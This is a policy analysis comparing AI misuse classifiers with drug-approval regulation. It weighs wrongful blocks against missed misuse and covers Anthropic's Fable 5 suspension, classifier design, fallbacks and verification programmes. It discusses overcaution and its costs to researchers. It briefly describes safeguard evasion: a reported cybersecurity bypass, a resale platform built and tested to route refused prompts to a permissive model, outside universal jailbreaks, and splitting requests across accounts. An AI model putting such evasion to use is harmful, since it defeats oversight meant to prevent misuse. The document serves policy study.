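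The judges mostly explained that a known risk would create less legal liability. They should know how courts treat such cases, so this is good evidence that a company could expect more trouble from an uncertain risk than from a known one. It is weaker evidence of omission bias, because both choices meant selling a drug that might kill people. The judges also read only probabilities, with no account of a particular patient, so the experiment can't show how much a named victim would matter.

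Whether people dislike uncertainty can depend on how high the risk is. In a survey of 266 business owners and managers in North Carolina, respondents avoided uncertain estimates when the average risk was low but preferred them when it was high. Similarly, a dying patient may see hope in an untested drug. The chance that any one AI request leads to a disaster is very low, and uncertainty tends to make people more cautious when the risk is that low.

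Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty should often make people bolder, because they can learn from the result. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice and has two options. The familiar treatment works half the time. The other has an unknown success rate, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100% but also averages 50%. If the patient tries the uncertain treatment first, keeps it if it works and switches if it fails, he can expect about 8% more successes than if he used the familiar treatment both times. The benefit depends on being able to switch after a failure, so for AI models the argument supports looser thresholds only where a single failure wouldn't be catastrophic.

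Caution can also accumulate without anyone choosing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency has sometimes multiplied together pessimistic figures for several inputs. If three unrelated inputs each have only a 5% chance of being that bad, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three will be. An AI company would make the same mistake if it multiplied the highest plausible values for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would do, then treated the result as its best estimate.

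### Several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, sees the FDA as guarding its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, drug companies and patients' groups, which can push it toward either caution or speed. It looks careless if it approves a dangerous drug, but slow or heartless if it holds back one that desperate patients are demanding. In his account, how fast the agency acts depends on which audiences are watching and what they want.

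The theory predicts that patients with an organised group behind them will wait less than those with an obscure disease and nobody to speak for them. Carpenter found in earlier work that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases that kept patients in hospital longer. That fits his theory, but the agency might just have been giving priority to sicker patients.

Carpenter and Ting ask which companies' drugs each kind of error affects. In their model, a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. After each test, it can apply for approval, pay for another test or give up. They assume that testing costs a small company more than a large one. If a small company applies after little testing, the regulator suspects it of avoiding a test that its drug might fail, and is more likely to reject the drug. As a result, the regulator wrongly rejects more good drugs from small companies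 and approves more bad drugs from large ones.

After a long period of testing, the pattern reverses. A small company that has kept paying for expensive tests probably has a good drug. A large company can afford to keep testing a weak one, so the regulator has more reason to doubt a large company's drug.

Carpenter and Ting tested only the predictions about bad approvals. They looked for drugs that later needed serious new warnings, or that another developed country withdrew or never adopted. Among larger companies with long development times, the more experienced ones had fewer bad approvals, as the model predicts. The evidence on short development times was mixed. They couldn't test the prediction about good drugs from small companies, because it is almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere have wrongly rejected.

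A lone researcher who asks an AI company for looser safeguards is in a similar position to the small drug company. She may be as trustworthy as a scientist at a large laboratory, but she will find it harder to prove. If the model applies here, she will face more wrongful refusals even if nobody at the AI company is biased against her.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The most severe penalty Anthropic has faced over its safeguards followed a report from researchers rather than an attack. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality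 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Older models remained available, so the order in effect turned every request to Fable 5 into a fallback.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report contained a single demonstration of an attack, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If Anthropic is right, letting those particular answers through did almost no harm. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and tests of what the researchers obtained can't show what a variation on their method might have obtained.

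The government explained itself less fully. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, but that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that he also said publicly that his department had worked closely with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

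Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they knew how much the bypass exposed. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the bypass had exposed all of that ability, attackers could have done serious damage while the government was still studying the report.

The argument for keeping the models offline until Anthropic had built a new classifier is weaker. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, restoring access sooner would have carried little extra risk. The public evidence doesn't show when the testers reached that view, so officials may not have known it in time.

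The dispute also put Anthropic at a disadvantage with the public. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe research showing that when a government body and an industry group give different estimates of a risk, people tend to move towards the higher one, whichever side it comes from. A company that calls a bypass minor will therefore struggle to reassure people once the government has treated it as an emergency.

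A reported bypass can cost the company far more than the harm it does. Suppose Fable 5 brings in $10 million a day, so an 18-day withdrawal costs $180 million. If one reported bypass in 100 leads to such a withdrawal, each report has an expected cost of $1.8 million, even if no attacker ever uses the method. That is 18 times the $100,000 of harm assumed earlier for a missed misuse.

Anthropic's response was more detailed about jailbreaks than about wrongful blocks. It trained the new classifier, set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. For the extra wrongful blocks in coding and debugging, it promised only to keep refining the system, with no target or deadline.

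A stricter classifier may not protect a company from another episode like this, because a wider safety margin also creates more minor bypasses. If officials react to the mere existence of a bypass, regardless of how much it helps an attacker, the more cautious company could attract alarming reports more often. Anthropic's proposed shared severity scale would help officials tell minor bypasses from serious ones.

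### The pull of customers

The new wrongful blocks were visible. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported them along with the model's return, and Paubox notes that some security professionals had already complained about blocks on routine defensive work. A programmer who loses an hour to a false positive knows what happened and can immediately try a competitor's model.

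Since June, Anthropic has mostly moved towards blocking less, in both biology and cybersecurity. It publicised these reductions, which suggests that it expected customers to care about them. Better classifiers account for some of the improvement, so the reductions don't show that Anthropic gave up safety to please customers. But they are evidence that a company has some reason to count wrongful blocks.

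Competition may put less pressure on companies to reduce false positives than it seems to. OpenAI has warned that its safeguards can also block legitimate work. If every leading company fears the same government response, a customer who leaves one may face similar restrictions at the next.

Customers also influence a company in proportion to what they spend. Suppose programmers provide 40% of its revenue and toxicologists 0.1%. If a minor nuisance drives away one programmer in 50, the company loses 0.8% of its revenue. If constant blocking drives away half the toxicologists, the company loses 0.05%. It would gain 16 times as much from fixing the nuisance, even though each toxicologist has a much bigger problem.

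The order of Anthropic's changes fits this pattern. Anthropic eased its blocking of everyday health questions in August and of programmers' work in September, while professional biologists were still waiting. Risk could also explain this order, because a question about virology is more dangerous than one about a blood test. If Anthropic left a small, low-risk group blocked while it loosened restrictions on a riskier subject with more customers, that would favor the first explanation over risk, but its published figures are too broad to show whether this has happened.

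For some kinds of misuse, the incentives probably make companies too lenient, because they hear less about missed misuse than about wrongful blocks. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email is unlikely to learn that a chatbot wrote it, so she won't blame the company. A marketing firm that can't get its emails written will complain or cancel. Common crimes such as phishing made up most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cyberattacks, so the total damage from leniency could be large.

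The pressure to be strict is greatest for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where one failure could lead to a national scandal or a government order. A large drug company that runs into those safeguards can negotiate for an exemption and threaten to take its business elsewhere. An independent toxicologist has little to bargain with, and hardly anyone will notice if she gives up.

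## Does the comparison with drug approval hold?

Opponents of AI regulation have used drug lag to argue against holding back AI models. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article written in response, argues that people blame the FDA when a drug does harm, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for a good one. It adds that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the economy.

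Applied to misuse classifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A wrongful block, like a delay to a good drug, does harm that hardly anyone sees, while missed misuse, like the approval of a bad drug, can end in a scandal.
2. People who expect more blame for one kind of error will guard against it more than the harm justifies.
3. Drug regulators have done this, and their caution has cost more lives than it has saved.
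4. AI companies are in much the same position as drug regulators.

Therefore, AI companies probably set their thresholds too strictly.

The claims about hidden harm and blame fit classifiers for rare, catastrophic misuse better than classifiers for everyday crimes such as phishing, where a company is seldom blamed for the misuse it misses.

The history of drug approval supports the claim that regulators can be too cautious about some drugs, but the argument depends on their being too cautious overall. American delays in approving drugs probably led to many deaths in the 1960s and 1970s. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, however, standards should be looser for the deadliest diseases and stricter for most of the illness it covered.

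AI companies also differ from regulators in that they can lose customers by blocking them, whereas the FDA loses no sales when it delays a drug. This gives an AI company a reason to be lenient, as a drug maker would have if it approved its own products. But losing a vaccine researcher's $20 subscription costs the company almost nothing, even if her vaccine would have saved many lives.

### Reasons for more caution than with drugs

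A patient who takes a new drug accepts some risk in the hope of getting better, but someone who dies in an attack planned with a chatbot's help never agreed to the risk. Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on a stranger than to let a patient choose one. The cost rule can include that view by giving extra weight to harm to strangers. With the invented costs used earlier, counting that harm double would lower the cut-off from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

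Drugs can also harm people who never agreed to take them. Thalidomide's best-known victims were babies exposed in the womb. People who go without a vaccine because a classifier blocked the research didn't agree to that either.

The worst outcome of AI misuse may be far larger than any drug disaster. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of biological catastrophes that kill 1%, 10% or all of humanity. Even 1% is about 80 million people, 8,000 times as many as thalidomide harmed. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, while an engineered virus could spread from person to person.

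The worst drug disaster so far is therefore a poor guide to the worst that AI misuse could do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, warn against assuming that nothing worse can happen than already has. But they also say that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that anyone planning for a worst case should also consider how humanity would respond to it.

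Attackers adapt to safeguards, so a classifier's recall on last month's attacks may overstate its recall on next month's. A drug's side effects don't adapt to trials. If a drug damages the liver of one trial patient in 1,000, doctors can expect something similar in later patients. The developers who resold Claude to virologists, by contrast, wrote a test to check that they were avoiding its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the test used the platform to send prompts that Claude would normally refuse, and failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Later documents from the chikungunya project emphasised the functions that the altered virus had lost, not those it had gained.

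Drug companies may try to mislead regulators too, but the regulator knows who they are and will deal with them again. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even a profitable drug company has good reason to behave well, because its future profits depend on getting its next drugs approved. An attacker who can sign up again with another throwaway email address doesn't have that incentive.

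### Reasons for less caution

A blocked user can often turn to another model, but a patient waiting for a new drug may have no good alternative. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes being refused by one AI model and then designing parts of a vaccine with help from DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The researcher was soon ready to test the results, and asks what the first model's safeguard had achieved.

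If attackers can switch to another model as easily as wrongly blocked users can, the safeguard achieves very little, but a wrongful block also does little harm. If switching removes 90% of both costs, so that a wrongful block costs $1 and a missed case of misuse costs $10,000, the cut-off is still about 1 in 10,000.

The threshold should change only if one group can switch models more easily than the other. The resale platform switched automatically, but a hospital may have rules against sending patient data to a foreign company. If switching removes 90% of the harm from missed misuse but only half the harm from a wrongful block, the threshold rises to about 1 in 2,000, and the company should block less. This doesn't apply to help that only the best model can give.

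Companies can also correct a bad threshold much faster than regulators can correct a drug delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. Carpenter suggests AI policies may be easier to reverse than policies in other fields. Anthropic narrowed its biology block after about two months, while new drugs in the 1980s reached the United States an average of nearly two years after they reached Britain.

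But a short delay matters more when a product is soon out of date. If a company releases a new model every three months and takes two months to narrow the classifier each time, biologists can use its best model only one month in three. Correcting the classifier quickly also does little good once an answer has helped start a pandemic. Carpenter warns that the most severe risks could create conditions that are hard to escape.

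A decision about a heart drug mainly affects people with heart disease, while a badly written classifier rule can affect every field at once, blocking doctors, teachers and programmers on the same day. However, a company can block one subject and leave the rest open. Anthropic's broad biology block allowed it to release Fable 5 to programmers sooner. The warning about slowing the whole economy therefore applies much more to delaying a model than to releasing it with a strict classifier.

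In cybersecurity, subjects are harder to separate. *AI #173*, another post by the blogger thezvi, argues that nobody can distinguish attack from defence finely enough. In his view, Anthropic can't stop people bypassing its classifiers unless it allows similar requests or removes much of Fable 5's ability to code.

A classifier can block work on defences against the threat it is meant to prevent. Suppose it makes a biological attack 10% less likely, but also slows vaccine research so that any attack does 5% more harm. Expected harm then falls by only 5.5%. If the slower research made an attack 12% more harmful instead, expected harm would rise by 0.8%.

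A biology classifier can also cause a drug lag. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. But he worries that regulators will be too slow with medicines that AI helps develop, and warns them against "excessive skepticism". These views are consistent if AI is more dangerous than the medicines. But when a classifier blocks a drug researcher, the company's caution about AI can delay a medicine before it reaches the FDA.

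AI may make it much easier to find a promising molecule, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that AI does little to speed up proving that a medicine helps patients. Researchers therefore may not be able to make up time lost at the start. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a classifier's blocks delay its discovery by two months. If the trials take as long as they would have anyway, the delay leads to about 167 more deaths, as would a two-month delay at the FDA. If only one such molecule in ten becomes a usable drug, the expected loss is about 17 lives.

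### Evidence from trials and evidence from tests

Drug regulators can ask for trials that show both a drug's benefits and its harms. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* credits the FDA with making companies produce this evidence in an industry that had been largely opaque. AI companies have no comparable way to test a classifier's threshold, because they would have to let real attackers use models with different thresholds and count the attacks that followed.

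Tests of what a model can do are a weak substitute. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still argues that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the tests show that the danger is plausible. That is a reasonable defence of caution, but it doesn't show how strict the threshold should be.

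Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about drugs. A good trial of propranolol remains informative because the molecule doesn't change. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone, but that finding doesn't establish how much risk Fable 5 adds.

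Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug regulation has gaps too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. But drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, and can count them.

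Without this evidence, a critic can't show that a classifier prevented too few attacks to justify its blocks, and a company can't show that it prevented enough. But the company can learn much more about its wrongful blocks by sampling them.

### Who has to prove the danger?

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, an anonymous biologist attacked Anthropic's approach in a guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist rejects Amodei's comparison with drugs and aircraft, arguing that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States, yet inappropriate use of medicines isn't a major cause of death in either country. The biologist adds that American flying stayed safe after airline deregulation in 1978.

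Neither example tells us much about deliberate misuse. Someone who takes a medicine carelessly mostly endangers herself, which gives her a reason for caution that an attacker doesn't have. And the 1978 law let airlines set their own fares and routes but left federal safety rules in place.

The biologist's better point is that we remember the regulations that lasted and forget the ones that didn't, such as the American rules that once treated cryptography as a munition. Examples chosen this way make regulation seem to work more often than it does.

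The post's main argument is that all technology is dual-use, so those who want to restrict a product must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad, and a vivid story about a catastrophe doesn't show that. This is a sensible starting point for ordinary products, because few of them could help someone cause a pandemic. But under the cost rule, a company uses the best available estimate of both harms and places the burden of proof on neither side. It may have to act before the evidence is good.

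The biologist also complains that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's biosecurity tests. The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems that Anthropic had made available, to judge the company's competence, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The biologist admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken and that the private tests could be sound.

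These errors are a good reason to let independent experts check the private tests. But they are only weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, because a wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable than it is.

The biologist also argues that slow experiments limit progress in biology, so even a very intelligent model can't speed it up dramatically. If so, a model gives less help to someone developing a weapon or a medicine, and both missed misuse and wrongful blocks do less harm. Yet the post also says that AI could save millions of lives through biology, which would make wrongful blocks very harmful.

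David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, defended safeguards that September in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. The piece addresses the complaint that the danger is hypothetical, though it doesn't mention the biologist's post. Stiefel argues that Anthropic's report on misuse is clear evidence that people are trying to misuse AI, and he is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases it described.

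The report is strong evidence of attempted misuse in espionage and conventional weapons, but much weaker evidence in biology, where Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Disruption also didn't always last. The operator of the resale platform was back within days.

Stiefel says dual-use risks don't mean research should stop, and that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. He doesn't discuss wrongful blocks or say how strict a classifier should be. His argument supports having safeguards, while many of the biologist's complaints are about a classifier so broad that it blocked undergraduate coursework. The two points are compatible, but they don't settle whether a classifier should allow a question about virology.

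### Which lessons carry over

The conclusion that drug regulators were too cautious doesn't carry over to AI. Researchers reached it by comparing countries and estimating how many lives particular drugs would have saved, and nobody has done the equivalent for classifiers. Whether or not the FDA was too slow, a strict threshold could be right for questions about engineering viruses and wrong for questions about blood tests.

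The warning about ignoring the harm done by caution does apply to AI misuse, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous misuse is. A company that expects misuse to be catastrophic still has to know how much harm its blocks do before it can tell whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile. Montazerhodjat and Lo's case against a single standard for every disease applies too, since the harms from AI misuse also differ greatly between fields.

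Drug-lag estimates exaggerate the harm of delay when they count only the delayed drugs that worked. Critics of AI companies make the same mistake if they pick out one blocked question that would have led to a medicine and ignore all the similar questions that would not have.

Wardell's comparison of Britain and the United States suggests a better method. AI companies block different amounts of legitimate work, so researchers could compare similar laboratories that use different models and see which projects fall behind. They would have to account for other differences between the models, and for laboratories that switch models when they are blocked. Such a study could estimate how much work is lost to wrongful blocks, but not how many attacks are prevented.

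## What cuts wrongful blocks without letting more misuse through?

A company can reduce its wrongful blocks without waiting for a study like that. The easiest way is to raise the threshold for blocking, but that also lets more misuse through. Companies have tried to avoid this trade-off by improving the classifier or by changing what happens to the people it stops.

### A second check

In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic compares this to referring a request to a manager. At the reported rates, the probe would pass on about 550,000 of every 10 million requests, and the system would block about 5,000, or 0.05% of the total. Users would still get answers to the other 545,000 or so.

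The two-stage design did more to make a better classifier practical to run than to reduce wrongful blocks. Refusals had already roughly halved when the researchers began scoring questions and answers together. Testers also found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but screening took 50% more computation. Adding a lightweight first stage hardly changed the rate of refusals or serious weaknesses. Together with newer models and more efficient software, it cut computation by a factor of 5.4.

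Using the probe as the first stage brought the total saving to about 40-fold, because the probe reuses numbers the model already calculates. Without such savings, a company might have to screen its traffic with a worse classifier, which would block more harmless requests at the same recall.

The two checks also make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so each can offset the other's errors. Including the classifier's score is particularly important for scientists, because the probe on its own flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

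The researchers also tried to stop single words from causing false alarms, since one high score can cut off a whole answer. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and penalised it heavily for confident alarms in harmless text. This makes an answer less likely to be cut off for mentioning a toxin once.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks in the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

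A second check can also slow down people it doesn't block. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains that the Astra model pauses for extra reasoning at every turn and still blocks some harmless requests. The researcher blames a slow second classifier. If a second check delayed each of those 550,000 requests by five seconds, users would lose about 760 hours, compared with about 830 hours from the 5,000 blocks if each took ten minutes.

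### Teaching the classifier where the boundary is

If nearly all of a classifier's training examples that mention viruses are about weapons, it may learn to treat the word "virus" as a sign of danger. A virologist in Taiwan reports in the same forum discussion that OpenAI blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist suspects that the words "virus" and "replication" were enough to trigger the block.

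To fix this, a company can describe such harmless questions in the classifier's written rules, generate examples from the new rules and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier before reporting an 85% fall in biology fallbacks. The most useful examples are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Training on soup recipes does little, because the classifier already lets them through. Training on a question about acidity in infected cells, paired with one about making the same virus more contagious, helps the classifier distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones on the same subject. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating more examples of this kind and training on data that better represents real traffic.

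Attackers may also exploit each exception. If the rules allow clinical questions, someone planning an attack can pose as a doctor. So before releasing a retrained classifier, a company should also test it on new harmful requests that people have written to exploit the exceptions.

Retraining the classifier doesn't help people whose work an AI company blocks on purpose, such as virologists and penetration testers. A lot of legitimate cybersecurity work is blocked this way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work".

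### When is a weaker answer good enough?

A fallback makes each wrongful block less harmful without reducing the number of mistakes. It works best on easy questions, such as the one about giraffes, because a weaker model can probably answer them just as well.

On harder questions, the loss depends on how far apart the two models are. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some idea of the possible gap. It compares GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life science research, with GPT-5.5, the general model that OpenAI adapted to make it. OpenAI doesn't use GPT-5.5 as a fallback for the other model, but a biologist who had to switch between them would face these differences:

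| Task | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics analysis | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Applied life science research | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Predicting how changes to a lab procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% |

The biologist would lose about one correct answer in 80 on genomics and about one in 11 on finding errors in lab procedures. An amateur trying to make a virus is also likely to need the most help with practical laboratory work, so with the fallback, both of them would lose the most help on the same task. If the two models answered equally well, the biologist would lose nothing, but the company wouldn't slow down the attacker either.

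Small differences in accuracy can also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the stronger model gets each one right 95% of the time and the fallback 90%. If nobody corrects the errors, the stronger model will complete the task 36% of the time and the fallback 12%.

### Asking who the user is

The wording of a question doesn't always show whether it is dangerous. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know, but so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful request into several questions like this one. Because users can lie about why they are asking, Wybitul proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or a biosafety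 certificate.

Verification can help in the earlier example of 1,000 laboratories that send the same question, one of them for a weapons programme. Suppose the company's checks accept 90% of honest laboratories and 1% of dangerous ones. Among verified laboratories, the chance of misuse falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000, which is below the invented cut-off of 1 in 10,000. The company should therefore answer them and keep blocking everyone else. But if the checks accepted 10% of dangerous laboratories, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000, and the company should block verified laboratories too.

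Wybitul proposes that a company sort sensitive content into categories and require a different credential for each. Anyone could ask about basic biology. A user who wanted gene-editing protocols would have to prove her identity, which he estimates would cost less than $2 per person. Questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

Wybitul argues that offering verification in place of a refusal can only help legitimate users, since they can always decline it. That is right for users, but the public stays as safe only if very few attackers pass the checks. The proposal, which he hasn't tested, would also restrict some questions that models now answer. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, which he considers a minimal burden, but most of it would fall on people who study pathogens.

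AI companies now run several programmes based on the same idea. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for biologists. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, requires individual members to verify their identity and use hardware security keys.

| Programme | Who can join | What it allows |
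|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards |
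| OpenAI: Daybreak | Organisations and individuals | Security work with fewer refusals |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations | Biology research with OpenAI's main models |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Approved organisations | Advanced biology research with a specialised model |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 goes furthest in replacing classifiers with trust. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block its answers in real time. Instead, the company vets each customer, trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and looks for misuse afterwards. This means no classifier wrongly blocks an approved scientist's answers, but none stops a dishonest colleague with the same access either.

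Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defending software, shows how valuable verified access can be. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the programme's members, then numbering about 50, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first few months. That figure doesn't show how many they would have found with a weaker model. But the alternative at the time may have been no access to Mythos at all, since Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public.

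### What verification costs

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for access that afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target time, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

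A two-day wait for access is short for a planned project but very long during a cyberattack. A hospital that first applies after criminals have locked its records may not get access until most of the damage is done, so it has to apply before it knows it will need help.

Applying also takes time, so it is worthwhile only for users who would otherwise be blocked often. If an application takes four hours and a wrongful block wastes ten minutes, a user has to avoid 24 blocks just to recover the time she spent applying, so a nurse who asks about a toxin once a year has little reason to apply.

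Individuals who apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. Once approved, it needs separate permission to use Claude on behalf of clients, which is the main business of most testing firms.

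Joining Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the company doesn't store some business customers' data after answering, except to meet legal requirements or combat misuse. By default, members of the programme have to give this up so that Anthropic can monitor them. Their conversations may describe unfixed flaws, so a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI may also restrict its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them.

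OpenAI's biology programme excludes independent researchers. An organisation that joins must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person in charge of them. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if its members break the terms. OpenAI can end its access at any time without a refund. A large university can meet these terms more easily than a three-person laboratory.

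The Taiwanese virologist says researchers there often pay for their own accounts because their universities have no budget for one. In the same forum discussion, an American doctoral student in immunology says OpenAI's restrictions affect half the student's work. The student can't apply because the account is a personal one, even though the department pays for it. The student proposes a yearly check of researchers' backgrounds, transcripts, grants and publications. Another participant worries about scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to equipment and software.

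These complaints don't show how many researchers OpenAI excludes, but the exclusion is company policy. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a similar scheme for selected institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

One reason to prefer institutions is that a university can supervise its staff, investigate a complaint and confirm that a project exists. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accept individuals for some cybersecurity work, so they evidently think they can verify a person without an institution's backing. The greater possible harm in biology could justify stricter checks, but not a refusal to consider an immunologist whose department would vouch for her.

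Proving that someone is a scientist may not be enough either. In August, Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose lead researchers it had verified. Biologists and chemists among them were still limited to its Opus models. Certificates that are common in one country may also not exist in another. Wybitul suggests that companies individually review applicants who can't get them until there is a better solution.

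Approval can also end unexpectedly. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user says that OpenAI removed their access in July because their paid plan had lapsed, and that the system repeatedly failed to verify them again after they bought a new plan. Even approved users may run into blocks on permitted work, as Anthropic warns members of its own programme.

The most serious weakness of verification is that a dangerous person can have genuine credentials. All five biology cases that Anthropic described in September involved working scientists. An identity check can expose someone who pretends to work at a research institute, but not an employee who is secretly developing a weapon. Asking the institute to supervise its staff won't help if the institute itself runs the weapons programme, so companies still need to watch what verified users do.

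### Reviewing the whole account

A series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains how the company's investigators look for suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing, identify the user where possible, and then ban the accounts involved.

Reviewing accounts for patterns of flags, instead of blocking each flagged request, could spare many legitimate users. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an honest scientist's requests and 60% of an attacker's. If every flag causes a block, 64% of honest scientists who send 20 requests will have at least one blocked. If the company instead answers all 20 requests and reviews any account with six or more flags, it will review about 0.03% of honest scientists and 99.8% of attackers.

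This calculation assumes that all honest scientists get flagged equally often. A toxicologist's questions may look suspicious every day, so the company would still have to find out who she is or have an expert read her conversations. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. If he sends two requests from each of ten accounts, no account can reach six flags.

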